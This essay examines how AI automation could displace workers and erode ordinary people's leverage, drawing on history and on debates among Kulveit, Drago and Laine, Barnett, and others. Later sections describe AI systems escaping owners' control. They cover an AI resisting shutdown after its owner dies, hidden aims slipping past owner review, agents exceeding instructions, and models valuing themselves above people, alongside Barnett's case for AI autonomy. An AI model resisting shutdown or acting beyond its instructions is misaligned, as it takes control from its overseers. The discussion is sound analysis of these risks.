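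The more important difference from electricity may be upgrades. A factory that installed a weak motor in 1900 had to buy a better one later, but a firm that already uses an AI service gets the next model through the same connection. Suppose a quarter of firms use AI, it does 10% of their clerks' work, and a new model raises this to 50%. If those firms cut staff in proportion, a tenth of all clerks' jobs disappear, equal to four years of retirements, even though the share of firms using AI has not changed.

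There is little evidence so far that AI installs itself. The share of firms using AI rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points in the next 24, but technologies normally spread faster once early users have shown that they work. Firms' forecasts have also become more accurate. Research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as described by TechInformed, found that in 2023 use grew only about half as fast as firms had expected. By late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. If AI were overcoming the usual obstacles by itself, use should be well ahead of what managers plan, but so far it is only slightly ahead.

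### Capability dates and displacement dates

Forecasts often give a year by which AI will be able to do most office work. That year is closer to the earliest date at which office workers could lose their jobs than to the likely date, though readers take it as the year when they will. Adoption can take decades. Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone exchange in 1891, but American telephone companies converted most of their exchanges from the 1920s onwards, and some were still using manual ones in the 1970s. A firm that could replace its clerks still has to trust the system, change its procedures, settle who is liable for errors and find it cheaper than the clerks.

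Employers can stop hiring before AI does the work if they expect it to do so soon. The young people they would have hired lose out, but nobody counts them as displaced because they never had the job.

Slow adoption also does not mean that workers have plenty of time. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and it had hardly spread by 1813. By 1850 the handloom weaving trade was almost gone.

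Recessions can also bring the delayed effects forward. The Economist expects that if AI does displace people on a large scale, it will do so in a downturn, when firms reorganise and cut jobs they could already have done without. AI use might then rise gradually for years while employment holds up, until a recession eliminates in eighteen months as many jobs as retirement could have absorbed in ten years. The Economist suggests watching for rapid productivity growth alongside weak real wages, output per person growing faster than 2.5% a year in the United States, rising profits, and heavy job losses across many industries. Most of these signs would appear only after the losses had started, whereas the hiring of young people has already changed.

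## Why those who gained in the past still needed those who lost

Even when machines ruined a trade within a generation, the people who profited still depended on ordinary people. The owners who put handloom weavers out of business needed other workers to run the power looms, customers to buy the cloth and constables to guard the mills. The government needed taxes from all of them and soldiers from many of their families. Because they were needed, ordinary people often got something in return, such as better pay, schools or a say over taxes.

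Being needed did not always help people. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers but could force them to work, so they conceded almost nothing. Caribbean sugar planters often found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep enslaved workers alive. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, English labourers got higher wages even though Parliament tried to cap them, but lords in much of eastern Europe later tied their peasants to the land. People who are needed win concessions only when they can withhold what they offer and when conceding is better for the other side than forcing them.

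David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". Slavery is a serious counterexample. His claim fits the free citizens of industrial countries much better, and he mostly had them in mind.

### Workers and schools

Early factory owners had little use for educated workers. In 1841 fewer than 5% of working men in England, and about 2% of working women, had jobs that strictly required reading. The government spent almost nothing on teaching the poor. By 1900 elementary schooling was free and compulsory. Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that manufacturers helped bring this about because they expected to profit from it.

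They argue that as owners accumulated machines, each extra machine earned less unless workers had the skill to use it well. Each person can learn only so much, so a country gains more skill by teaching many children a little than by teaching a few a lot. Poor families could not borrow to pay for school, and a single firm had little reason to pay because a worker it had trained could leave for a competitor. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who founded schools would mostly be helping others. So owners wanted the government to provide schools, even though they would pay much of the tax.

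In a simplified version of the model, output equals √(K × H), where K is machinery and H is workers' skill, and owners and workers each receive half. Workers have 50 units of skill without schooling, and each unit of money spent on schools adds one more. If owners have savings of 40 and spend it all on machines, output is about 45. Spending 10 of the 40 on schools would lower it to about 42. But if owners have savings of 150, spending it all on machines gives an output of about 87, while spending 100 on machines and 50 on schools gives 100. The owners' half rises from about 43 to 50, even though they paid for the schools, and the workers' half rises by the same amount.

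Primary schooling in England expanded at roughly the same time as industry's demand for skilled workers grew. The share of English children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers led in only 10 of the 90 classes, which alarmed them into lobbying for technical education.

Galor and Moav also tested the idea on the parliamentary vote for the Education Act of 1902, which created a system of publicly funded secondary schools. Of 562 members of Parliament (MPs), 221 voted for it, 115 voted against and 226 abstained. MPs from counties with more workers in skilled occupations were more likely to support it, even after adjustment for the county's income and religion. Adjusting for party cut the estimated effect by more than a third and left it only marginally significant. Conservatives voted 155 to 3 in favour and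 Liberals 98 to 19 against. Galor and Moav argue that skilled industry also made counties more likely to elect Conservatives, so it influenced the vote partly through party.

That is possible, but the parties also had a religious reason to disagree, since the act gave the Church of England a role in the schools and Protestants outside that church objected. The measure of skilled occupations also combines engineering with shops, banking and the professions, so some MPs may have been pleasing middle-class parents rather than manufacturers. Galor and Moav's case is stronger because the same measure did not predict how MPs voted on an income tax bill that year. The vote is modest evidence that employers' needs contributed to public schooling, but it is no evidence that they were the main cause.

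Schooling may also have mattered earlier than Galor and Moav suppose. In *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England*, de Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis (2026) found that the spread of schools helped children enter apprenticeships in skilled trades early in industrialisation. Skill and industry would still be linked, but this would weaken the claim that owners built schools once they needed them, because the need existed long before the government acted. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar process in South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments paid for mass education to develop their economies, and both became democracies about two generations later.

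### Taxes

Rulers usually needed money most urgently for war. They could seize it, but collectors and soldiers cost money, peasants hid their grain, and merchants could move their wealth abroad. Asking an assembly of taxpayers to agree was often cheaper, but the assemblies wanted something in exchange. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued in 1985 that European states grew partly out of coercion, and that ordinary people's resistance forced rulers to offer protection and accept limits on their power. Charles I, for example, governed England without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Parliament used the opportunity to take away several of his powers.

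Not everyone who paid taxes was represented in Parliament. The Parliament of 1640 represented people with property. Labourers soon began paying tax on their beer but did not get the vote for more than two centuries.

The value of people's cooperation can be put roughly as

loss to the government = revenue × share that comes from people × share of people who refuse to pay.

When people refuse to pay taxes, a government will not make a concession that costs more than the revenue it would lose or the cost of forcing them to pay, whichever is lower. Suppose it raises 100 units, 80 of them from people's wages and spending. If a quarter of those people refuse to pay, it loses 20, so it would rather make a concession that costs 15. If only 20 of the 100 came from people, the same refusal would cost it 5, and it would reject the concession. In either case, it would also reject the concession if forcing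 people to pay cost only 3.

### Soldiers

For most of history, rulers could not have used an army of millions. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which the countries were at war:

| Century | Size of army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
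| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 480,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.8 million | 3.4% |

Before railways, an army mostly ate what it could find nearby, so a very large one would soon have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in Italy in 1859. In wars after that date, great powers' armies were on average about two million larger than before, and the share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher. Governments could not find that many men among the poor alone. Most great powers that still let richer men avoid service, for example by paying for a substitute, ended these exemptions in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century.

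Onorato and colleagues say that governments expecting war tended to take control of railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. If governments that wanted large armies had also built more railways, the railways would look more important than they were. Onorato and colleagues also found no general jump in army size after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army. The revolutionaries had linked citizenship to military service, but their call-up of a large number of men in March 1793 set off widespread resistance and a civil war in the west of France (Tilly 1995).

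Higher taxes on the rich were one of the things people got in return for mass service. Before 1914, no country taxed high incomes at more than 10%. In the advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate rose from an average of 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, attribute this to a demand for fairness. People thought that if the government conscripted poor men's labour, it should conscript rich men's money too. In Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve adds that if the cost of war were the main reason, the countries most desperate for money would have taxed the rich most, but they did not. Democracies raised taxes on the rich more in response to mobilisation than other governments did.

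*The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that countries whose factories and buildings were badly damaged in the war raised taxes on the rich much less than other countries did, because governments wanted owners to rebuild. Soldiers had a weaker claim on the rich in countries that also needed the rich to rebuild.

The need for mass armies has already shrunk. After about 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, the share of people that great powers mobilised for war fell to roughly its level before 1859. The evidence that missiles caused this is thin, since great powers have fought few wars since then and nuclear weapons also made huge armies less useful. In most rich countries, top tax rates later fell well below their wartime peak, and Scheve does not expect them to return to that level if drones and professional soldiers fight future wars. But those countries kept elections,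 pensions and public schools. Perhaps people can keep their rights after losing the leverage that helped to win them, though these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

### Governments that live on oil

Rulers who sell oil depend less on taxpayers, but researchers disagree about whether this makes their governments less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on exporting oil had more authoritarian governments, in the Middle East and elsewhere. The same was true of other minerals but not of other commodities. Ross found some support for three possible reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of it. It can also spend more on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without the changes in education and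 work that usually come with wealth and tend to favour democracy.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. The families that rule the Gulf monarchies were in power before anyone found oil there, so comparing countries can make an older difference look like an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it came to rely on oil or minerals. They found no such tendency and, if anything, the opposite. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect on three standard measures of democracy and political freedom. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American countries with oil have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

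Ross and a colleague later replied that the effect appears only from about the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the income. This is reasonable, because a government can neglect its taxpayers only if the oil money reaches it. It also narrows the claim, which now rests on a few decades and on countries that differ in many other ways.

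Rulers with oil vary widely in how they treat their people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and a small circle around the president kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did when he took power during a rebellion.

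Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast at the end of the 1960s. Its government has saved much of the income in a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway is often cited to show that a democracy can receive a windfall without its leaders ceasing to care about citizens, and it does show that, but its leaders still need Norwegians to pay taxes. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a quarter of taxpayers refused to pay, the Norwegian government would lose about 18% of its revenue, and the Saudi government about 6%.

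### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine expect AI to affect governments generally in the way they think oil has affected many. In their account, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes and profits and can remove them from power by voting or revolting. If AI does the work, income comes from the companies that own the AI. Governments then have no financial reason to pay for schools, and companies have none to pay for staff. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents still wanted human teachers, nobody with money would have a reason to fund them.

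They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil, partly because AI could also replace the soldiers and clerks whom oil states still employ. Oil also runs out, so a sensible ruler develops other industries and educates people to work in them, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI would not run out, and it would keep improving.

Another essay in *The Intelligence Curse* argues that competition between countries makes it hard for governments to simply choose to be kind, because a country that spends heavily on people who produce nothing may fall behind one that does not. Its example is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many men, and power and wealth spread more widely. The evidence on ancient inequality is thin, but the mechanism resembles the one Onorato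 and colleagues found with railways, in which technology determines how many soldiers a ruler can use.

The comparison with oil has weaknesses. If Haber and Menaldo are right that oil does not usually make governments less democratic, the best evidence for the resource curse disappears. An oilfield also sits in one place under one government, whereas several companies sell AI and their customers can switch. Competition could push prices down towards costs and leave little profit for anyone to live on. The gain would then go to AI's buyers, which helps households only if they have money to spend. Drago and Laine themselves say that culture and institutions can resist an incentive for a long time, and they regard Norway as proof that good government can be enough to avoid the curse.

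### Which needs would remain

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of these needs together, whereas in the past, people who lost one kind of leverage usually kept others. The table shows roughly what leverage would remain in each scenario.

| Needed from people | Partial automation | Full automation, human owners | AI systems in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and skills | Yes, though less in some trades | Only where buyers want a person | Probably not |
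| Taxes | Yes, mostly from wages and spending | Little, since owners have most of the income | No |
| Soldiers and police | Yes, in smaller numbers | Few or none | None |
| Compliance | Yes, from most people | From the people who run the machines | Only if people could still disrupt them |
| Votes | Yes | If those who command the machines accept the result | If the AI systems accept it |

When automation is partial, employers may value the remaining skills more than before and keep supporting schools for that reason. They lose this reason once machines can supply skill more cheaply than people can. In the example with savings of 150, suppose a unit spent on AI adds two units of skill and a unit spent on schools adds one. Owners would then spend nothing on schools. Parents and voters might still want schools, but they would no longer have employers' support.

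Government revenue in most rich countries still looks very different from an oil state's. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, and most of the rest came from taxes on wages and household spending. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that mix comes to resemble an oil state's. If it did, the leverage taxpayers once had would pass to the owners of AI, who could threaten to move their data centres as merchants once moved their money.

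Governments also rely on people to carry out orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, around 70,000 people marched against East Germany's communist government, and the security forces held back. A ruler with 100,000 police officers has to keep most of them willing to obey, even though their parents and neighbours are among the people they police. A ruler whose security forces were largely automated would have to persuade only those who controlled the machines, perhaps a few hundred people, and could afford to pay them very well. Rulers have little reason to make concessions when using force is easier, so automation would limit what people could win even if they could still withhold a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues add that better surveillance could let a government stop unrest before it began.

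People whose work is no longer needed could still protect themselves by voting. A retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and a majority without jobs could elect a government that taxed the owners of AI. Voting is good protection under partial automation, when people still count the ballots and staff the courts and the army. Under full automation, it protects people only if those who give the machines their orders accept the result. Voters would be in a strong position if an elected government had firm control of the machines before people lost their other leverage, and in a weak one if a company or a president had that control.

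Kulveit and colleagues also worry that elections could continue but decide less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Laws could become too complicated to use without AI. Duvenaud expects voters to keep electing politicians who promise to protect jobs but then find that competition with other countries prevents it. He says that no one ever had a referendum on building nuclear weapons, which is nearly right, though Swiss voters rejected a ban on them in 1962.

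Duvenaud thinks protest would fare no better. He says governments tolerate blocked roads and demonstrations partly because most people have to be at work, and he doubts they would keep doing so if 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do. Wiblin objected that people who could cause so much trouble would not seem powerless. Duvenaud replied that this is why a government would crack down on them, and that it would no longer need to let people move freely so they could work. His account is plausible, but it includes a period when people without jobs frighten their governments, and they could use that period to demand legal control over AI.

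If AI systems were in control, people could not be sure that withholding anything would matter, and how they fared would depend on the systems' goals.

### People whom nobody needed

Ordinary people were not always useful to the powerful before AI. Chiefs in the Scottish Highlands valued their tenants partly as fighting men until the British government broke the clans' military power after the rising of 1745. The chiefs then became landlords who wanted rent. During the Napoleonic Wars, many on the west coast also wanted labourers to gather and burn seaweed for an alkali used to make soap and glass, and landlords lobbied for the 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the wars, the price of the alkali collapsed. Landlords evicted tenants to make room for sheep, as others had done before them, and some paid for their tenants' passage to Canada.

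The historian Patrick Wolfe drew a similar contrast in North America, where colonists wanted the labour of enslaved Africans but mostly wanted the land of Indigenous peoples. Indigenous nations had some leverage while Britain, France and later the United States competed for their furs and their help in war. After 1815 the United States no longer faced a serious rival in the east. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory, but the federal government did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 its soldiers began driving about 16,000 Cherokee west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died.

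The weavers and telephone operators lost their trades, but they held nothing else that their employers wanted to take. The Highland tenants and the Cherokee lived on land that others wanted. Most workers displaced by partial automation would be in the operators' position, but under full automation people might be in the position of the tenants and the Cherokee, because they use land and energy that could be wanted for other purposes.

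## What changes if those who gain are not human

The people who gained from past displacements were human, like the people who lost. Both groups were mortal, caught the same diseases, could marry each other, and often shared a religion. Some of these ties helped the losers even when nobody needed their work. People would share these ties with human owners of AI, but would share few or none of them with AI systems that directed resources themselves.

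### What human winners and losers shared

The rich sometimes fix a problem that hurts the poor because it hurts the rich too. Cholera killed about 30,000 Londoners between 1832 and 1854, and the city kept pouring sewage into the Thames. In the hot summer of 1858 the river smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly use the rooms beside it. They took less than three weeks to pass a law that paid for new sewers. Shared needs also affect markets, since owners who eat bread have a reason to keep farms and bakeries running.

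Marriage can blur the line between the two sides within a few generations. After 1066 the Normans took nearly all the land that English lords had held. In the late 1170s Richard FitzNigel, the king's treasurer, wrote that the two peoples had intermarried so much that one could hardly tell who was English and who was Norman, except among unfree peasants, most of whom were English.

The children of people who lost out could also end up among those who gained. Power looms ruined William Carnegie, a handloom weaver in Dunfermline, Scotland, and he took his family to Pennsylvania in 1848. His son Andrew started work in a cotton mill at 13 and became one of the richest steelmakers in the world. Very few weavers' sons became that rich, but many became foremen or shopkeepers.

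Shared moral ideas gave the people who lost out something to appeal to. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the Indigenous peoples of the Americas were fully human and that nobody might take their liberty or property. Charles V's New Laws of 1542 forbade Spanish colonists to enslave them and were meant to phase out the grants that entitled colonists to Indigenous labour. Colonists in Peru revolted and killed the viceroy, and Charles withdrew the part about the grants.

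Finally, the people who gained from past displacements died, so none of them could keep their wealth or power forever. The railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt left about $100 million in 1877, mostly to one son, and his descendants had spent or divided most of it within a few generations. Death ends political power more abruptly. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, the Soviet government announced an amnesty that released more than a million prisoners.

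### When being human was not enough

In Virginia, planters and the Africans they enslaved had children together and worshipped the same God. The colony's assembly evidently thought these ties were strong enough to help the enslaved, because it passed laws to prevent that. A 1662 law gave a child the status of its mother, so a planter could own and sell his own children. A 1667 law established that baptism did not make anyone free. In 1691 the assembly banished white people who married Black or Indigenous people, and required owners who freed someone to pay for that person's passage out of the colony.

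Conquerors often did not bother with laws. In 1904 the Herero, in what is now Namibia, rose against German settlers who were taking their land and cattle. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into a desert and ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man they found within the German borders. The German government cancelled the order that December, after objections in Germany, but thousands of survivors then died in labour camps. Historians usually estimate that more than half of the Herero died, and some estimate four-fifths.

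Shared humanity gave the losers some chance of better treatment, though often only for their grandchildren, and the winners could suppress it. It would be wrong to compare AI only with generous mill owners. The table lists which ties would remain if those who gain were not human.

| Tie | With human owners of AI | With AI systems in control |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs | The same as everyone's | Electricity, chips and cooling |
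| Marriage and descent | Possible, though the rich mostly marry the rich | None |
| Joining the winners | By buying shares or founding a firm | Perhaps by copying a mind onto a computer, which nobody can do |
| Moral and religious ideas | Largely shared | Learned from human writing, to an unknown depth |
| Death | Divides fortunes and ends careers | None, since a copy can carry on |

The first row of the table may matter most. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy organised around AI might stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on, even if nobody intended to harm them. Human owners would notice if food supplies failed, because they need food too.

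### How property could turn into control

Companies now own AI systems, and they answer to human shareholders and directors. Control could pass from the owners to the systems without any change in the law. The owner of a haulage firm, for example, might start by approving routes that an AI system suggests. She might then let it book lorries, buy fuel and hire drivers within a budget, because competitors who do so can answer customers in seconds. Kulveit and colleagues point out that hiring a person brings taxes, safety rules and minimum wages, while using an AI system brings almost none of these, so the law encourages firms to hand over more of the work.

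Soon she can't check much of what the system does. Suppose it makes 2,000 decisions a day, she has time to review 40, and 1% of the decisions serve some aim other than hers. She would come across one of these roughly every two and a half days. That is often enough to notice a pattern, if she can recognise a bad decision. She also has to be able to act on it, and by then she may have no staff who know how to run the firm without the system.

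The next step could come when the owner dies or sells. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, imagines an AI system that faithfully serves a billionaire. After his death, it might keep pursuing what he would have wanted and resist anyone who tried to shut it down or transfer it. Something similar could happen while he was alive if he changed his mind and the system kept following his earlier wishes. In both cases, the system would have done what its makers intended until he died or changed his mind.

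Barnett describes two other routes. Developers might try to give AI systems one set of goals and end up giving them a slightly different one, or they might create independent AI systems on purpose, much as parents want children with lives of their own. In his earlier essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett recommends giving capable AI systems legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people to get what they want.

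An AI system could control property without rights of its own, however, by acting through a company, which can own land, sue and sign contracts. British law requires every company to have at least one human director and requires directors to use independent judgment, but a court would struggle to tell whether a director was doing so or routinely approving whatever the system proposed.

### Are states and companies already artificial agents?

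The political scientist David Runciman thinks that people have handed power to artificial agents before. In *The Handover*, he calls states and corporations robots that people began building a few hundred years ago. They can do far more than any individual and need never die. They have made people richer, safer and healthier than earlier generations could have imagined, although he thinks they may yet prove destructive. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, these "artificial persons" pursue projects that outlast the people in them and handle more information than anyone could alone.

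If Runciman is right, people have some experience of living under powerful agents, such as states, that have no body, family or natural lifespan. The results have been mixed, but most people would rather live in a modern state than without one.

The main reply is that states and companies consist of people. People who work for a cigarette company can get ill from smoking, although the company itself cannot. In the 1990s Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, told the public that the company manipulated the nicotine in its cigarettes. Every order a company gives has to pass through people who can refuse it, leak it or carry it out badly.

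Runciman accepts much of this. The Kirkus review of *The Handover* quotes him as calling corporations and states "both like and unlike AIs", and New Statesman (2023) reports his view that politics "remains rooted in the human dimension of the state". He expects that giving AI more political power would produce better answers to policy questions, but with less accountability and humanity. His comparison is most useful as a warning about combining AI with corporations or states. A company in which AI systems made the decisions and did the work would keep its legal powers and indefinite life but lose the employees who could object.

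### Barnett's case for a peaceful decline

Barnett doubts that losing control would necessarily be bad for people. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems kill people, take their wealth or make the planet unliveable, from a peaceful kind, in which people keep their rights and property but their share of wealth, status and decisions shrinks, perhaps to very little. His precedent for the peaceful kind is the decline of the landed aristocracy, which Millidge had used as a warning. Barnett points out that industry mostly created new wealth instead of taking it from landowners, so an aristocrat could live better than his grandfather while his class mattered less, and could do very well if he invested in factories.

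This shows at most that such a decline can be painless. To argue that it could be good, Barnett adds the moral premise that a being's claim to freedom and a share in shaping the future depends on what kind of mind it has, not on whether that mind runs on cells or chips. Most people now think the aristocracy's decline was good because everyone else counted too. If advanced AI systems have rich minds and coherent preferences of their own, he argues, they count as well. People let their children grow up, acquire power and pursue their own aims, and he sees no moral reason to refuse a sufficiently sophisticated AI the same.

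He also asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its preferences whenever it wants something else. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks much AI safety work proposes treating AI this way. He accepts that people know far less about how AI systems would behave than about how children turn out, so he would extend freedoms to AI gradually.

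The manufacturers who overtook the aristocracy wanted country houses, titles and well-connected sons-in-law, so landowners still had things to offer them. AI systems might want none of these, which makes the aristocracy a weaker precedent than it looks. The economy was also growing when Highland landlords evicted their tenants, but the tenants got little of the new wealth. David Duvenaud takes a less cheerful view even of the aristocracy, telling Wiblin that the landowners could see industry coming and still mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

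Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett, objected that the groups that overtook the aristocracy did so by earning wages. He argued that AI systems probably could not earn much more than their running costs, because anyone could make more copies and some would work for just enough to cover those costs. People also start with all the wealth. Barnett answered that freed slaves had gained some independence through paid work even though most received no property, and that AI systems might earn more than their costs until there were very many of them. Finnveden's objection is strong against the idea that AI would grow rich as the middle class did, but it does not rule out the haulage firm's problem, in which the system directs wealth that still legally belongs to someone else.

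In comments under a post announcing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Ian Turner asked Barnett what people could offer in trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett said that they could live on what they owned, as retired people do. This assumes that AI systems would respect property. Turner also asked whether people's investments would earn as much as those that AI systems managed for themselves.

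Suppose people start with 90 units of capital that earn 5% a year, AI systems start with 10 that earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. After 47 years each side has about 900, so people are ten times richer but own only half of the total. After a century they own about 8%. People also have to live on something, and if they spend all of their returns, their capital stays at 90 and the AI systems overtake them after about 23 years. Barnett could accept these figures, since he does not mind a falling share. But in this example, people's protection would quickly come to depend on the AI systems' goodwill.

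Guillaume Corlouer challenged the moral premise, replying to Barnett that a system might plan and reason well without being conscious, and that preferences may not matter in themselves if nobody feels anything when they are satisfied or frustrated. If so, people would have given up their influence for the sake of beings with no welfare. Barnett thinks consciousness probably comes with the abilities an agent needs, since it seems widespread among animals, but nobody has a test that could settle this.

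The most important reply is that nobody knows what advanced AI systems would value, or what they would do if people could no longer stop them. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, divides what is new about AI into a flood of cheap thinking and one of new actors with goals of their own, whom she calls "new guys". Large arrivals of human newcomers have often alarmed the societies that received them, but those newcomers had much in common with everyone else.

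Grace also points out that everyone is born with one brain's worth of thinking and keeps some of it for their own affairs, such as working out which politician is lying. Those affairs become harder to manage when others can buy vastly more thinking to use against them. She doesn't think any one of these changes would be likely to cause extinction, and she would welcome plentiful thinking by itself. She worries about the combination, in which newcomers whose values are not good for people end up controlling most of the new thinking.

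Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have rich and varied psychologies instead of a trivial goal such as making paperclips. He may be right, but this would not answer Grace, because the settlers who took the Herero's cattle also had rich and varied psychologies.

### Do AI systems favour their own kind?

Several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, sometimes in large groups, have made it more urgent to know how such systems treat people and one another. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on questions with one correct answer. Each model saw the answers of seven other participants, all of whom gave the same wrong one. The researchers counted how often the model gave up its own answer to adopt theirs, and varied what it was told about who they were. Without labels, it did so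 13.3% of the time. With labels, the figures were:

| How the researchers divided participants | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Its own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue group and green group | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed other AI systems slightly more than they followed unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less, but that difference could be chance. They discounted a meaningless colour group far more than they discounted people. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for deferring to humans, or that the models assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

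Having one participant give the right answer did not help much either. When that participant came from the other group, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, on average 21.4% of the time across the three divisions. The increase was smallest when the other group was human.

In a 1990 experiment, people showed the same pattern much more strongly. They adopted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. The models' bias mostly vanished when the researchers told them to reason before answering. The rate at which they adopted wrong answers without group labels fell to 6.7%, and the average effects of the labels became too small to distinguish from chance. Many agents now reason before they act, so the experiment on models gives little sign of strong loyalty among machines.

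An earlier experiment found a larger bias in a more commercial setting. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, whose authors include Jan Kulveit, had models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. They used 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. Thirteen research assistants also made some of these choices without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, wrote the machine version, the choices were:

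| Item | Models chose the machine-written version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If the machine-written text had been better, people should have preferred it about as often as the models did. The gap between models and people is large for products, but only six people judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary. Models and people were equally likely to choose film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5. The models in the study are also several generations old.

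Laurito and colleagues also did not tell the models who had written each text, so the models may have been responding to a style that their training favoured. A seller who writes her own advertisements would be at a disadvantage either way. Laurito and colleagues expect such sellers to end up paying for an AI system just to get past other people's AI systems, a cost they call a "gate tax". They also think the same bias could gradually push people out of the market if AI agents did most of the buying and selling.

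Some hiring may already favour applications written by AI. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises a paper, revised in February 2026, in which researchers found a self-preference of 67% to 82% among major models judging CVs. In their simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants. The models preferred their own writing to that of both people and other models, so this looks more like a preference for familiar writing than a preference for AI writing in general.

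Whether language models appear to favour people or algorithms also depends on how researchers test them. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked models directly whether they trusted human experts or algorithms, and separately showed them examples of how well each had performed. The two methods gave conflicting results.

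### Do AI systems have values of their own?

A bias about whose text to pick is different from a set of aims. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looked for aims by giving models many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another. If a model's choices are consistent, researchers can give each outcome a score, called its utility, so that the model nearly always picks the outcome with the higher score. The paper reported that such scores fitted models' choices better as the models grew more capable. The researchers also used the scores to calculate exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treated as worth one Japanese life, and reported cases in which a model valued itself above people.

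Newer studies confirm the first result but cast doubt on what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven recent models and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. Scores fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices. But the paper describes a gap between these preferences and what the models did. A model that reliably says it would rather help one country than another may work no harder when the reward is help for the country it prefers.

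*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting in which it is deployed. This is evidence against treating an exchange rate between lives as a fixed feature of a model.

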